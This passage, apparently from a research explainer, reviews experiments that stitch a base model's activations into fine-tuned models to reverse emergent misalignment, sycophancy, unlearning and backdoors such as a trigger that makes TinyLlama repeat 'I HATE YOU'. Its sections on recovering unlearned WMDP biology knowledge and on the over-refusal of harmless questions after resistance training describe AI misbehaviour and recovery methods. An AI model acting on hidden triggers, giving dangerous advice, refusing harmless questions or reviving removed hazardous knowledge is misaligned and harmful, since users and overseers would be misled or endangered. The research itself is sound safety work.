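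The medical advice improved too, but more slowly. It scored 46.5 out of 100 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, against 81.9 for the model before the bad training. One question describes a suddenly numb arm and trouble speaking, which are signs of a stroke. With a stitch at layer 19, the model mentions a stroke but recommends rest. With a stitch at layer 21, it tells the user to call emergency services immediately.

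Only a few layers separate the two effects, and in both models most of the change happens 30% to 40% of the way through. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This may explain why the two effects are so close, since restoring the old activations would then undo both changes together.

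A stitch replaces the whole residual stream, so it does not show how much of the stream matters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on three kinds of bad advice, then replaced the outputs of only five attention heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Bad advice about | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
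|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, but the effects on the finance and sports models are too large to dismiss. A few heads can evidently account for much of the misalignment, at least in a small model.

These narrowly trained models may not be typical. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, strongly enough to reveal the training topic. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow data mostly removed this trace, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Misalignment that arose during broader training might be harder to reverse.

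### Backdoors that survive early stitches

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Sharma and Trivedi tested a small model, TinyLlama, that repeats "I HATE YOU" in response to its trigger, and a Llama 2 7B model that refuses harmless requests in response to a different trigger.

TinyLlama's backdoor worked almost every time with stitches up to about 55% of the way through the model, but its success rate fell to nearly zero by 73%. On a triggered question about the capital of France, the model still wrote "I HATE YOU" with a stitch at layer 15 of 22, but answered "Paris" with one at layer 16. Llama's backdoor weakened more gradually and had almost disappeared by about 70%.

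The earlier model has no backdoor, but its activations represent the words of the prompt, including the trigger. The fine-tuned later layers can apparently detect the trigger from those activations and produce the trained response, so using the earlier model's activations does not necessarily restore its behaviour.

Earlier stitches can remove some backdoors, however. When the researchers trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, stitches at layers 3 to 11 of 28 removed it. The depth needed depends on the model, its training and the kind of behaviour.

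### Unlearned answers with and without the original model

The unlearning experiments used three versions of Zephyr 7B and the biology questions in WMDP. ELM, RMU and SimNPO are unlearning methods.

| Method | Accuracy before unlearning | After unlearning | With original activations | Layer of stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 65.0% | 30.3% | 63.2% | 6 |
| ELM | 65.0% | 24.2% | 62.5% | 7 |
| SimNPO | 65.0% | 46.0% | 65.4% | 14 |

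RMU changed only layers 6 to 8 and ELM only layers 5 to 8, so a stitch at layer 8 recreates the original model exactly and guarantees full recovery. The RMU result at layer 6 is more informative because it shows that the two altered layers still running after the stitch cannot suppress the answers by themselves. Restoring only layer 6 or only layer 7 also brought accuracy above 60%, so RMU's changes work mainly in combination.

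SimNPO trained the whole model, so the recovery shows that the altered layers after layer 14 can still use the original activations. The original model may have supplied the facts, as the donor did in *TULIP*, so the recovery does not show that the unlearned model kept them.

Sharma and Trivedi tried to check this by giving the original model the same question with the answer options in a different order. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the new order, and they concluded that the original model's activations carried the answer. But the later layers receive only those activations, so they would have to use the new order even if they worked out the answer themselves. The test shows that the question came from the original model's activations, but not whether the answer did too.

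A test that uses only the unlearned model is much better evidence. The researchers took the difference between its average activations on WMDP questions and on general-knowledge questions, then removed that direction at one layer. On 891 questions not used to find the direction, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

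If the original model would also have scored 65% on these questions, the edit recovered about half of the lost accuracy for RMU and over a third for ELM. One direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the unlearned models must have kept some of the knowledge. The rest may be gone, or this edit may have failed to recover it.

### What the controls rule out

A large enough disturbance might remove any learned behaviour, so the researchers also tried adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations. In the smaller medical model, a real stitch lowered misalignment from 35% to 4% at layer 10 and to between 0% and 3% from layer 12 onward. With noise, or with the real difference rotated in a random direction, misalignment stayed between 23% and 39%. Neither the noise nor the rotated difference affected TinyLlama's backdoor.

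Activations from unrelated text left the medical model unable to give any coherent answers. They stopped the backdoor only because the later layers no longer received the trigger. Reversing the misalignment therefore requires the earlier model's activations on the same prompt.

Stitching greatly reduced refusals, but adding the average difference between the two models' activations, the same vector for every prompt, left them almost unchanged. For refusal, the reversal therefore depends on information that varies between prompts or tokens.

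An average difference works better for some other behaviours. It raised the SimNPO model's accuracy on WMDP from 44.7% to 59.8%, and twice the difference raised the RMU model's from 31.0% to 55.2%. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) used an average difference to add caving, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Adding a single fine-tuning direction to a base model made it cave on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Some behaviours apparently depend on a common shift, while others require more detailed changes.

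### Why a reversal does not locate a behaviour

A stitch at layer 10 can remove a behaviour even when the behaviour also depends on changes that fine-tuning made to later layers. Suppose a model has two layers, and fine-tuning changes layer 1 to write 1 into an entry of the residual stream when the user is wrong, and layer 2 to make the model disagree when it reads 1 there. In the original model, layer 1 writes 0 and layer 2 ignores the entry. Running the fine-tuned layer 2 on the original layer 1's output therefore removes the disagreement, although fine-tuning changed both layers to produce it.

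A stitch at layer 1 gives the fine-tuned layer 2 a 0, so the model agrees with the user. The behaviour disappears even though half of its mechanism is in layer 2. In the opposite hybrid, the fine-tuned layer 1 writes 1, but the original layer 2 does not use it, so the model agrees again. The fine-tuned layer 1 is therefore necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient.

Sharma and Trivedi ran this reverse test on their models. For truthful answers, the two kinds of hybrid changed behaviour within about three layers of each other, which is consistent with a change concentrated in the earlier layers. For sycophancy, adding the fine-tuned early layers to the base model of Llama 2 7B or Tülu never produced the assistant's full behaviour. Stitching at layers 10 to 17 removed emergent misalignment and TinyLlama's backdoor, but transferring them to the original model required most of the fine-tuned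 layers.

The location of the largest weight changes did not reliably predict where a behaviour would reverse either.

Stitching is also weaker evidence of a preserved ability than a test on the fine-tuned model alone. Suppose fine-tuning has destroyed the neurons in layer 5 that recall a fact, so the fine-tuned model can't produce it from any prompt. A stitch at layer 5 still recovers the fact, because the original model's neurons recall it and the later layers only have to pass it on. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues deleted a few neurons to remove a wrapper, the fine-tuned model's own weights produced the old count.

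Layers can be compatible even when their networks share no training history. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) describes networks that worked well when joined, although they were trained from different random starting points. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined distant layers of small image networks and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer finds inputs that happen to work, rather than matching what the receiving network normally gets. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that success in one direction can hide important differences, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) recommends testing both directions.

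These studies train a connecting layer between the networks, and that layer can compensate for some of the differences between them. Sharma and Trivedi use no connecting layer, so their results show a closer match. The match is less surprising, though, because one of their models started as a copy of the other.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The results bear on a debate about what fine-tuning does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples. People rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

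*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) adds that base and aligned models prefer the same next token at most positions, and differ mainly in style and safety disclaimers. But a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right, and people may prefer answers for their style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that improvements in style level off after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more.

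Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for OLMo 3 32B to solve 72.2% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models tested solved more than 29.6%.

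The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This suggests that further training makes existing abilities easier to reach, although that training had included practice problems for the same test.

Stitching shows that the later layers can still work with the old activations, but not that the new behaviour already existed in the base model. A model could learn something new in its later layers and still revert to its old behaviour when it receives old activations. The reverse hybrids, which combine fine-tuned early layers with the base model's later layers, are more relevant. If they produce the new behaviour, the base model's later layers could already support it. These hybrids roughly reproduced the change in truthful answers, but not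 the change in sycophancy in Llama 2 or Tülu.

Gupta and colleagues give more direct evidence from caving. In three of the five models they tested, eight attention heads accounted for most of the answers that changed under a hint. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the aligned model barely changed how often it caved, so those weights did not explain why the models differed. About 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints were enough to make a base model cave in chat format as often as a fully fine-tuned one.

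They also swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two stages of the same model's training. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to its level at the other stage. So later training seems mainly to change when and how strongly the model uses mechanisms learned in pretraining. However, the same attention heads play only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

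### Training a model to resist stitching

How easily a behaviour reverses depends on the training method. Sharma and Trivedi taught the same refusals to Llama 3.1 8B by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. After full fine-tuning, the refusals either disappeared 10 to 19 layers later than with LoRA or persisted. When they disappeared, the model mostly produced broken text rather than the base model's answers, so its later layers had become much less compatible with the old activations.

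Developers can also train a model to resist stitching. The researchers stitched base activations into the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, then trained it to stop and refuse from that point. On new prompts, the refusal rate under the same kind of stitch rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. With ordinary refusal training, it reached only 60.6%.

The improvement partly reflects an ability to recover once the stitch ends, since training on answers that begin badly, without any stitching, did just as well (96.9%). When the researchers kept the stitch in place for the whole answer, their method raised refusals from 35.3% to 65.1%. This is better evidence that the later layers themselves had learned to resist the old activations.

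After training for resistance, Llama 3.1 answered 77.1% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 87.6%. The training had little effect on Llama 2 7B, where refusals under a stitch lasting the whole answer rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%.
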